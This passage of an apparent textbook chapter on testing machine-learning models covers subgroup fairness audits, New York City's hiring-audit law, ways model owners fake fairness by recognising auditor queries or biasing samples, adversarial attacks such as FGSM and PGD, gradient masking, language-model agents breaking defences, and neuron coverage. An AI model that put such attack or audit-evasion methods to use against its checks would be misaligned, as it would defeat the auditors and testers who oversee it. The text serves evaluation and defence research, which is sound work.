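Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,048 subgroups, and the number triples with each further attribute. Kearns and colleagues prove that searching them for one the model approves at an unusual rate is equivalent to *weak agnostic learning*. This means finding a rule that predicts labels better than a constant guess whenever such a rule exists, without assuming that any rule fits the data well. The auditor uses the model's decisions as labels and tries to predict them from the protected attributes alone, weighting mistakes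 so that always guessing "yes" does no better than always guessing "no". If the model approves a subgroup at an unusual rate, membership of that subgroup predicts its decisions better than a constant guess. Conversely, any rule that beats a constant guess identifies a subgroup with an unusual rate.

Weak agnostic learning is computationally hard in the worst case for almost every interesting class of rules, and so is the subgroup audit. In practice, ordinary learning algorithms often do well on such problems, so an auditor can use them to search for subgroups that the model treats unfairly, though the search may miss some. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes 2019 experiments in which models trained with common fairness methods often passed when each attribute was tested separately but showed substantial violations for combinations of attributes.

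Combining results across jobs can also hide disparities. Bommasani and colleagues studied about 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics had screened with online games between 2018 and 2022. Across all applications, its models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when positions were analyzed separately, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received a quarter of all applications from Black people. Pymetrics had tried to remove such gaps from each model it produced.

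Testing hundreds of positions makes false alarms likely, since even twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of raising at least one. Bommasani and colleagues therefore applied the *Benjamini–Hochberg correction*, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported violations to 5%. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × k/m, where k is its place in the list, and counts only the results up to that point as violations. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants. The researchers note that this uncorrected figure may matter just as much in law, because a regulator can choose to investigate a single employer.

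*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited five years of records from a public employment agency in Barcelona. Men and women did equally well overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries the agency shortlisted women at 0.786 times the rate of men. The ratio for non-binary candidates was 0.295, but that estimate is much less certain because the data included only 285 of them. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce but were absent from the records. Comparing selection rates can't detect this exclusion, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate.

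### Matching one group to another

Comparing averages shows that groups fare differently, but not which people are affected. FlipTest, which Black, Yeom and Fredrikson published in 2020, finds them using *optimal transport*, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. For two groups of 500, the tester pairs each green applicant with a purple one so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, then counts the pairs in which the model approves only one partner. In the example above, 70 pairs might favour the green partner and 40 the purple one, and the difference of 30 equals the gap in approvals. If the counts were 40 and 40, the approval rates would be equal, but the tester could still check whether the 40 purple applicants who lost out have something in common, such as short careers. The partners resemble real people, unlike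 many of the pairs that Themis generates. For larger problems, the researchers trained a neural network to supply approximate partners. The result depends on how the tester measures distance, and a pair with different outcomes is worth investigating but doesn't prove discrimination.

*Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2026) uses transport to test the fairness of models that predict a number, such as a pupil's grade. Its statistic 𝒯 measures how far the data would have to move for the model to count as fair. 𝒯 is the squared *Wasserstein distance*, or transport cost, from the observed data to the nearest distribution on which the model meets the fairness criterion. Moving a person to another group has infinite cost, so only the other features and the labels can change.

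For a linear model, when the criterion is equal average predictions, their formula simplifies to

𝒯 = p₀p₁Δ² / ‖ρ‖²,

where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' shares of the sample, Δ is the gap between their average predictions and ‖ρ‖ is the length of the model's vector of weights. Suppose the groups are equally large, Δ is 2 grade points and ‖ρ‖ is 4. Then 𝒯 is 0.0625, the square of 0.25. Moving every pupil's features by 0.25 changes each prediction by one point, up in one group and down in the other, which closes the gap.

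The test multiplies 𝒯 by the sample size and compares the result with a scaled chi-squared distribution, which describes how large that result could get by chance. In this simple case, the calculation reduces to the ordinary z-test for two averages. The method is more useful for other criteria and for nonlinear models, and it shows which features would have to change. On synthetic data, it raised fewer false alarms than permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels many times to see how often chance produces as large a gap. On real data, it found significant gender disparities in predicted school grades. A test of averages will miss differences between groups that have equal averages but very different spreads. Because changing groups has infinite cost, the test also treats every group label as correct.

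### What New York City requires

Auditors of real hiring tools often lack those labels. The best evidence comes from New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021), the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers may not use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

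According to NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an audit must report the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. It must also divide each rate by the highest group's rate to give an *impact ratio*. If a tool scores candidates, the auditor counts those above the median score as selected. This can mislead if the employer interviews only the top tenth, because two groups may be equally likely to score above the median but not to reach the top tenth. Auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. They may also pool data from several employers and kinds of job, which can hide the disparities that Bommasani and colleagues found in single positions. The law sets no minimum impact ratio and requires no action when a tool does badly, although other discrimination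 laws still apply.

Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Some of the data were worthless as evidence, such as the scores one audit took from a random number generator. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the city does not let auditors infer it.

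The researchers calculated how much the missing people could change the impact ratios. Suppose the race of another 100 applicants in the loan example is unknown. If all of them were purple and the model refused them all, the purple approval rate would be 120/600, or 20%. If it approved them all, the rate would be 220/600, or 37%. The green rate is 30%, so the ratio of purple to green could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.22. By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants were distributed among the groups like the known ones, the figure was 28%.

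### Owners who know they are being audited

A model's owner can also cheat an audit if they can recognise the auditor's queries, perhaps because the applicants look artificial. The owner can then use a fairer model for those queries and the usual one for everybody else. In the loan example, approving 30 more of the auditor's purple applicants would erase the gap the auditor measures.

Model owners can choose which records they hand over to an auditor. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara showed in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2020) how to select decisions so that the groups' rates match, while keeping the sample close enough to the full data, in Wasserstein distance, that the selection is hard to detect. Gerchick and colleagues mention a related risk, "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or the model that gives the best figures. A larger sample doesn't help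 if the owner has chosen it. The auditor needs to compare the answers from the audit with evidence the owner doesn't control, such as decision letters collected from applicants.

### Who complied?

Under Local Law 144, employers can often avoid an audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The law applies only if a tool's output is decisive, counts for more than any other criterion or overrules other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their tool meets this test, so those without reports or notices had not necessarily broken the law. Two employers could use the same tool and only one of them would need an audit. The researchers call it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation.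 Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results, because a published audit could help someone sue them for discrimination.

The State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the responsible department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

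Federal policy has moved the other way, with a 2025 executive order from President Trump targeting disparate-impact liability, the legal doctrine behind the four-fifths rule. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that traditional civil rights law is one of the few existing ways to hold anyone accountable for automated hiring. New York City's enforcement may become stricter, as its consumer and worker protection department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new data analysis division. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies in November to inventory their automated hiring tools.

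## How is robustness tested by searching for the worst input?

A tester can show that a model lacks local robustness with a single bad input, however unusual, whereas comparing approval rates requires a representative sample of people. The tester starts from an input that the model classifies correctly and searches that input's perturbation set for a version that the model misclassifies, called an *adversarial example*. With white-box access, the tester can use the model's gradients to guide the search.

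### Following the slope

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the search as a maximisation problem:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over every change δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here y is the right answer and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model does. L is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The search uses the loss rather than the model's answer because the loss changes gradually as the input changes, while the answer stays the same until it flips. Unlike training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss, an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it.

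For a small change, the loss is roughly linear:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d,

where gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises with feature i. The box limits each feature separately, so the attacker can maximise each term separately, by moving feature i up by ε if gᵢ is positive and down by ε if it is negative. This gives the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014:

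x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

The predicted rise in the loss is ε × (|g₁| + … + |g_d|). Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 features, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large effect.

Suppose a loan model uses only income x₁ and requested amount x₂, both scaled from 0 to 1, and approves when the score s = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 is above zero. An applicant at (0.50, 0.45) has a score of 0.10, which the logistic formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts to an approval probability of 0.525. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) × (4, −2), or about (−1.90, 0.95). With ε = 0.02, FGSM therefore lowers the income and raises the requested amount, which gives (0.48, 0.47). The score falls to −0.02 and the model refuses the loan.

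For a linear score, no point in the box is worse than this corner. If ε were 0.01, the score could fall by at most 0.06, to 0.04, and the calculation would prove the model robust for this applicant. In a neural network, the slope changes from point to point, so one large step may miss a violation that several small steps would find.

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes those small steps:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(g⁽ᵏ⁾)).

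The step size is η, and P is the projection, which moves any feature outside the box back to the nearest allowed value. With η = 0.01, two steps take the loan applicant to (0.48, 0.47). A third step would lead to (0.47, 0.48), outside the box, and the projection would return it to (0.48, 0.47). Testers often run PGD from several random starting points, because a single run can get stuck where the loss is higher than at nearby points but the model's answer is still correct.

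Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model err. In outline, it minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that applies until the answer is wrong. The penalty is based on the highest score of any wrong answer minus the score of the right one, which is positive exactly when the model errs. An attacker without access to gradients can search at random. The Square Attack, for example, alters random patches of a picture and keeps the changes that make the model's scores worse.

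### Training on the attacks

Developers can use the same search to make a model more robust. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss. *Adversarial training*, in the form that Madry and colleagues published in 2018, looks for the weights with the lowest average worst-case loss:

min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

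In each round, PGD approximates the inner maximum by finding a high-loss version of each training example. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those versions, and the next round attacks the new weights. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. The resulting robustness depends on the attack, since the network is trained only on the changes that PGD finds.

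### When the gradient leads nowhere

Researchers report *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. This is only an upper bound on the true share, because a stronger attack might cause more errors.

The loan model shows how far off the bound can be. Multiplying its score by 1,000 changes no applicant's decision. But the applicant at (0.50, 0.45) now has a score of 100, and p is so close to 1 that a computer rounds 1 − p to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero, so FGSM and PGD never leave their starting points. A tester would report that the model is robust for this applicant, although it still refuses the loan at (0.48, 0.47). Croce and Hein found the same problem in a published image classifier. Nearly all its gradients were zero until they divided its scores by a constant.

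A model with *gradient masking* has no useful gradients for an attacker to follow, but it still has adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, whose papers argued without proof that they withstood white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker.

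They found three causes and a way around each:

- **Steps in place of slopes.** *Thermometer encoding* turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes in colour leave the code as it was, and a few flip a digit, so there is no slope to follow. The researchers ran the real encoding to get the model's answer, but used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient.
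- **Randomness.** Another defence resized and padded each picture at random, so a change that fooled the network once might fail the next time. The researchers optimised the change over many random versions. The defence's designers had dismissed an attack over that many versions as "computationally impossible".
- **Very long computations.** PixelDefend used an image generator to clean each picture before classifying it. Gradients can shrink to nothing or explode over such a long calculation, so the researchers again used an approximation to compute them.

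The table gives accuracy under attack for ε = 0.031, about 8 steps on the usual 0–255 colour scale. The results for the resizing defence are on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and the others are on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

| Defence | Designers' figure | Under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
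| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same radius. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training therefore made the network less robust, because the encoding's designers had trained the network against a weak attack.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

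1. A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fails.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.
5. A larger radius doesn't make the attack more successful.

Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had shown the second sign in its designers' own tests, where adversarial examples made for a different network reduced its accuracy to 67% and the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the list of signs does not cover every kind of masking, as Athalye and colleagues had acknowledged.

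### A standard attack and a leaderboard

Athalye and colleagues recommend *adaptive* attacks, which testers design after studying the finished defence. Designing them takes skill and time, and the people who propose a defence have little incentive to break it. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings that anyone can run.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They start with steps of 2ε and check at set intervals whether the loss is rising. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised it, they halve the step size and return to the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy as its loss. The other uses the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this ratio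 unchanged, so the trick in the loan example would not work against it. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the fourth is the Square Attack. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One network had a robust accuracy of 89.48% against PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 0% against PGD with the ratio loss. On another, FAB never succeeded, but the Square Attack reduced accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44% without using gradients. A tester who ran only one attack could have concluded that either model was highly robust.

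RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its organisers restrict the kinds of model they consider, because a standard attack can't reliably test every design. Developers might also tune their defences to beat AutoAttack, so the organisers accept results from adaptive attacks and aim to show the lowest known accuracy for each model.

AI systems may eventually do much of this adaptive work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents try to break published defences. Their agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code, and a stronger language model broke 21% of the real ones. These results date from March 2025, and models have become far more capable since.

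### Robust accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 75.28% when AutoAttack may change each colour value by up to 8/255. Madry and colleagues' 2018 model scores 44.04% on the same test. The best model scores 31 points higher but still gets about a quarter of the pictures wrong under attack. The average over all 98 models in this category is 53.44%. For ImageNet, where the limit is only 4/255, the average over 30 models is 46.69%. The newest entries in the paper date from 2024.

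Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. The best standard CIFAR-10 model gets 99.5% right, 5.9 points more than the most robust one. Part of any such gap may come from differences in design. Bunzel found that the average gap for this category was 12.01 points against the best standard model, but 7.59 points against standard models of the same or a similar design.

Recent work has also tried to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training. Fast methods replace PGD with a single step, but they risk *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks while still resisting the single-step attack it trains on. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) presents a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and a small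 network averaged 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. This was slightly better than the strongest earlier fast method, though a PGD-based method did better still with several times the compute.

### Agents that rarely fail

A tester can also search for situations in which a robot or a driving program fails. The model is then an *agent*, which acts repeatedly in an environment, and the input is the starting situation, such as a robot's pose or the shape of a track. The test may reveal only whether the agent failed, so the tester can't tell whether a small change to the input brings the agent closer to failing.

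Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. It fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more than the agent's entire training had taken. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often, so the researchers trained a second network on records from those versions to predict how likely a given starting pose was to end in a fall. They then repeatedly drew a batch of random poses and tested the one with the highest predicted risk until the agent fell.

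In the median case, this took 33 episodes. The search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing. For a simulated car, the search found a crash in 1.1 minutes after 5 minutes of training, compared with 2.7 hours for random testing.

To estimate how common failures are, Uesato and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They test risky situations more often than these would naturally occur, and give each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

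failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ W(xₜ) × Cₜ.

Here n is the number of episodes, and Cₜ is 1 if episode t ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The weight W(x) is the natural probability of situation x divided by the probability that the tester picks it. If the tester picks a pose 50 times as often as it would naturally occur, a fall from that pose counts as 1/50 of a fall. For the humanoid, 15,000 episodes were enough to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000.

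Even a poor predictor gives an estimate that is right on average, as long as every situation that can cause a failure has some chance of being selected. But if the predictor gives some dangerous poses almost no chance of being selected, a short test will probably miss them and underestimate the risk. This could happen if the finished agent fails in ways that its earlier versions didn't.

The mazes in which DeepMind's navigation agents failed came from a different search, which needs no predictor. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues repeatedly changed a maze's layout to make the agent do worse. Kohli and colleagues report that the agents kept failing even after the researchers removed many of the walls. When one agent failed in a maze, others tended to fail there too, including some with very different architectures.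 This suggests that the failures came partly from the agents' training, since a flaw in one network would not explain failures in the others.

### Do small boxes matter?

Uesato and colleagues searched only among situations that the agent could naturally meet. Most research on image classifiers instead searches within a small box or ball around each picture, called an *Lp ball* after the family of distances that define it. Critics doubt that these regions describe real changes or real attackers. A person would hardly notice a picture shifting sideways by one pixel, but the shift can change some colour values by their full range, which puts the picture far outside the box. A dishonest loan applicant has no reason to adjust every figure by one hundredth when they could invent a much higher income. *Ares*, a 2022 paper on simulating attackers and defenders, argues that this unrealistic view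 of the attacker is one reason practitioners don't take the threat seriously. It cites a survey in which an organisation said that such attacks looked "futuristic".

A model that is robust to one kind of change may not be robust to another. Athalye and colleagues note that adversarial training on L-infinity-bounded changes gives only limited protection against attacks that use a different distance measure.

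Defenders of the small box reply that robustness within it is a minimum requirement. A model that passes may still be unsafe, but one that changes its answer because of invisible noise has a problem. The box also allows every defence to be tested in the same way, and it avoids the oracle problem because the right answer stays the same inside it. With larger changes, someone has to look at each picture and decide what it now shows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds a scientific reason to study robustness even if nobody attacks the model. Models that outperform people on ordinary inputs can do no better than random guessing on slightly altered ones, which suggests that they make decisions in a fundamentally different way from people.

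Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that searching small boxes around inputs is a necessary but insufficient test of robustness. They point out that this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, although the attacker's goal, the limits on the attack and the measure of success were all clear. Researchers have since moved on to language models, where "harmful" output has no formal definition, the attacker may type anything, and gradients are a poor guide to choosing words. These differences make weak evaluations harder to detect, and Rando and colleagues fear another decade without meaningful progress.

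They also discuss the opposing view that the field has finally moved from an artificial exercise to real security problems, which are inevitably messier. They agree that demonstrating a real vulnerability is useful even when nobody can measure the harm precisely. But for research aimed at scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, formal problems like the small box, because researchers can tell whether they are making progress on them.

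## When has a model been tested enough?

A search that finds no violation may have stopped too soon. Testers of ordinary software have the same problem and often measure their progress by *code coverage*, the share of a program's code that the tests have run. *Statement coverage* counts the instructions run, and *branch coverage* counts the outcomes reached at each decision. Suppose a loan program has a special rule for applicants over 100. If every test applicant is between 20 and 70, a coverage report will show that the tests never ran that rule.

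Code coverage reveals almost nothing about how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The code multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, and usually the same lines run for every input. Everything the network has learned is in the weights, so two networks with identical code can make opposite decisions. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks, including image classifiers, driving models and malware detectors, and covered 100% of the code in every case.

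### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a unit that combines the numbers it receives into one output, and it counts as active if this output is above a threshold t. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates:

NC = (neurons with output above t on at least one test input) / (all neurons).

Suppose a small loan network receives an applicant's income x₁ and requested amount x₂, both scaled from 0 to 1, and has four neurons:

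n₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
n₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
n₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
n₄ = max(0, 0.5 − x₁)

Two test applicants produce these outputs:

| Applicant (x₁, x₂) | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.7) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

With t = 0, the first applicant activates two of the four neurons, and the two applicants together activate three, so coverage is 75%. The fourth neuron responds only to incomes below 0.5, which neither applicant has. Adding an applicant at (0.3, 0.2) would raise coverage to 100%. Coverage also depends on the threshold. With t = 0.25, the original two applicants activate only n₁ and n₃, so coverage is 50%.

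In the experiment with ten random inputs, neuron coverage was below 34% for every network at t = 0.75. Pei and colleagues also found that different kinds of input tend to activate different neurons. In a digit classifier where each picture activated about 84 neurons, two pictures of the same digit shared an average of 74 active neurons, while pictures of different digits shared 46.

### Searching for disagreement and new activity

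DeepXplore, the tool that came with this measure, tests several networks trained for the same task. It looks for inputs that they classify differently. At least one of the networks must be wrong about such an input, so the tester doesn't need labels. It can't detect a mistake that all of them make.

The search starts from an input x that every network puts in the same class c. DeepXplore picks one network j at random, and a neuron n that no test has activated yet. It then changes x step by step, using gradients, to increase

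Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂fₙ(x).

Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n. The first term keeps the other networks' answers the same, the second pushes network j towards a different answer, and the third activates the new neuron. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the three. The user can also restrict the changes, for example by letting DeepXplore only brighten or darken a whole picture.

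DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network from 2,000 starting inputs. One driving model correctly turned left on a photograph of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

To see whether the coverage term helped, the researchers ran the search on pictures of digits three times with it and three times without. With it, DeepXplore found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements, but the altered pictures were 7% to 30% further from the originals. Pei and colleagues regard the greater distance as a gain in diversity, since many small variations of one picture may expose the same fault. However, distance from the original is a poor measure of how many different faults a search has found.

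Full neuron coverage is also too easy to reach to be a good stopping rule. Starting from 35 photographs, DeepXplore took under a minute to reach 100% coverage on classifiers that distinguish 1,000 kinds of object, with some hard-to-activate layers left out. The ordinary test set already covered every neuron in the detectors of malicious PDF files, yet DeepXplore still found hundreds of disagreements between them.

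*DeepGauge* (2018) therefore introduced finer criteria. *K-multisection coverage* divides the range of each neuron's outputs on the training data into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If n₁ ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k is 4, the two loan applicants reach two of its four sections. *Boundary coverage* counts how often the tests push neurons above or below their training range, and *strong activation coverage* counts only how often they push neurons above it. *Top-k coverage* counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test. On a digit classifier with 148 neurons, adding 10,000 adversarial examples to the 10,000 ordinary test pictures raised boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. However, this also doubled the number of tests, so some of the increase might have come from having more pictures.

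In *DeepTest* (2017), Tian, Jana and colleagues used neuron coverage to test driving models. Their tool applies nine kinds of change to road photographs, including blur, rotation, fog and rain, and looks for combinations that activate new neurons. It relies on the metamorphic relation that the car should steer in much the same way when only the weather or the light changes. Combining the changes doubled neuron coverage on average compared with the original photographs. The tool found thousands of errors in three of the best models from a public competition run by the online school Udacity. Some of these errors may not occur on real roads. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports the criticism that fog and rain filters can't reproduce complex weather. A later tool, DeepRoad, used a trained image generator to make more realistic snow and rain.

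*TensorFuzz* (2018) brought *coverage-guided fuzzing* to neural networks. This kind of fuzzer makes random changes to inputs and keeps any changed input that increases coverage, to change again. In TensorFuzz, an input increases coverage if the network's activations on it are far from those on all earlier inputs. TensorFuzz found inputs that caused numerical errors and inputs on which a network and its lower-precision copy made different predictions.

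### Does higher coverage find more faults?

These tools found real errors, but coverage may not be the reason. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the tools more likely found them by searching for adversarial examples, which exist throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) concluded that the two are weakly correlated.

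Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran the most detailed test in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They extended two standard gradient attacks with a term that rewards spreading activity more evenly across a layer, which activates more neurons. By varying the term's strength, they made 2,095 test sets of 100 pictures each, with a wide range of coverage. The pictures were digits, small photographs and road scenes, and the eight networks they tested had between 478 and 563,210 neurons.

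For each test set, the researchers measured how many attacks succeeded, how natural the pictures looked according to two standard scores, and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible classes. They then correlated each measure with coverage for different networks, attacks and thresholds, which gave 64 correlations per measure. They counted a correlation as strong if it was at least 0.7.

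| Measure | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking pictures | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenly spread answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The design partly explains the first row. An attack that must also activate neurons has fewer ways to fool the network, and average success fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% at the term's greatest strength. The experiment therefore shows that pursuing coverage makes attacks less successful, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary test sets that happen to have high coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal of a search, though they don't call it useless.

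*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided searches with gradient attacks. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), the coverage-guided searches were worse at uncovering defects and at making models more robust.

A fair objection to judging coverage by attack success alone is that coverage was never supposed to count faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, point out that a test set of only extreme cases may reveal many faults and still leave most normal behaviour untested. But a developer who stops testing at some level of coverage needs a reason to think that few faults remain, and these studies provide none.

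### Surprise, spread and planted faults

Other researchers tried to improve the measure with *surprise adequacy*, which compares the neuron outputs for a test input with those for the training data. An input is surprising if its outputs are unlike any the network produced in training, and a good test set should contain inputs with many degrees of surprise. To turn this into a coverage figure, the tester sets a lower and an upper limit on surprise, divides the range between them into sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach.

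Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how widely the outputs of the neurons in each layer vary and how they vary together. It uses no thresholds or sections. Kim and colleagues show that it is a poor stopping rule because adding tests can lower it. For a single neuron, NLC is the variance of the outputs. If two tests give outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

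To keep the score from falling, Yuan and colleagues ignored any test that lowers it, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Starting with +10 and −10 gives a score of 100, while starting with +5 and −5 gives 62.5. On a large set of photographs, shuffling the order changed the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell how much remains to be covered.

*Mutation testing* measures more directly whether a test set can detect faults. The tester plants known faults, such as a badly chosen training setting, to produce versions of the model called *mutants*. The test set *kills* a mutant if its results distinguish the mutant from the original. Kim and colleagues made 101 mutants of an image classifier. The ordinary test set killed 44, and a set of adversarially altered pictures that didn't change the original model's answers killed 46. These figures are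 easier to interpret than a share of active neurons, but they are informative only if the planted faults resemble real ones. Researchers still lack a comprehensive collection of real faults for checking this.

### Coverage for language models

*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven coverage criteria on older open language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. It included the comparison missing from the DeepGauge experiment. The researchers started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered versions that it still classified correctly or 5,000 that it misclassified. On average, the misclassified versions raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the correctly classified ones. Nearly all the increase came from adding new texts, whether or not they revealed errors.

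Coverage was somewhat more useful for guiding a search. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered texts by random changes, such as replacing words with synonyms, and 15.89% of them fooled the model. The share was 16.04% when a fuzzer kept texts that raised basic neuron coverage, and 20.45% when it combined three criteria. This is consistent with the earlier studies, because the fuzzer was compared with random changes, which are much weaker than gradient attacks. Computing coverage also takes time that a tester could spend on more random texts.

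The researchers found that coverage ranked test sets correctly by diversity in 44 of 56 cases. They assumed that thousands of different texts are more diverse than slightly altered copies of a few. Kim and colleagues had already questioned this assumption for pictures. In their experiment, noisy copies of 100 random photographs produced nearly the same overall pattern of neuron activity as a full test set of 10,000. Coverage may still help a tester notice that a whole category of input is missing, as with the low-income applicants in the loan example.

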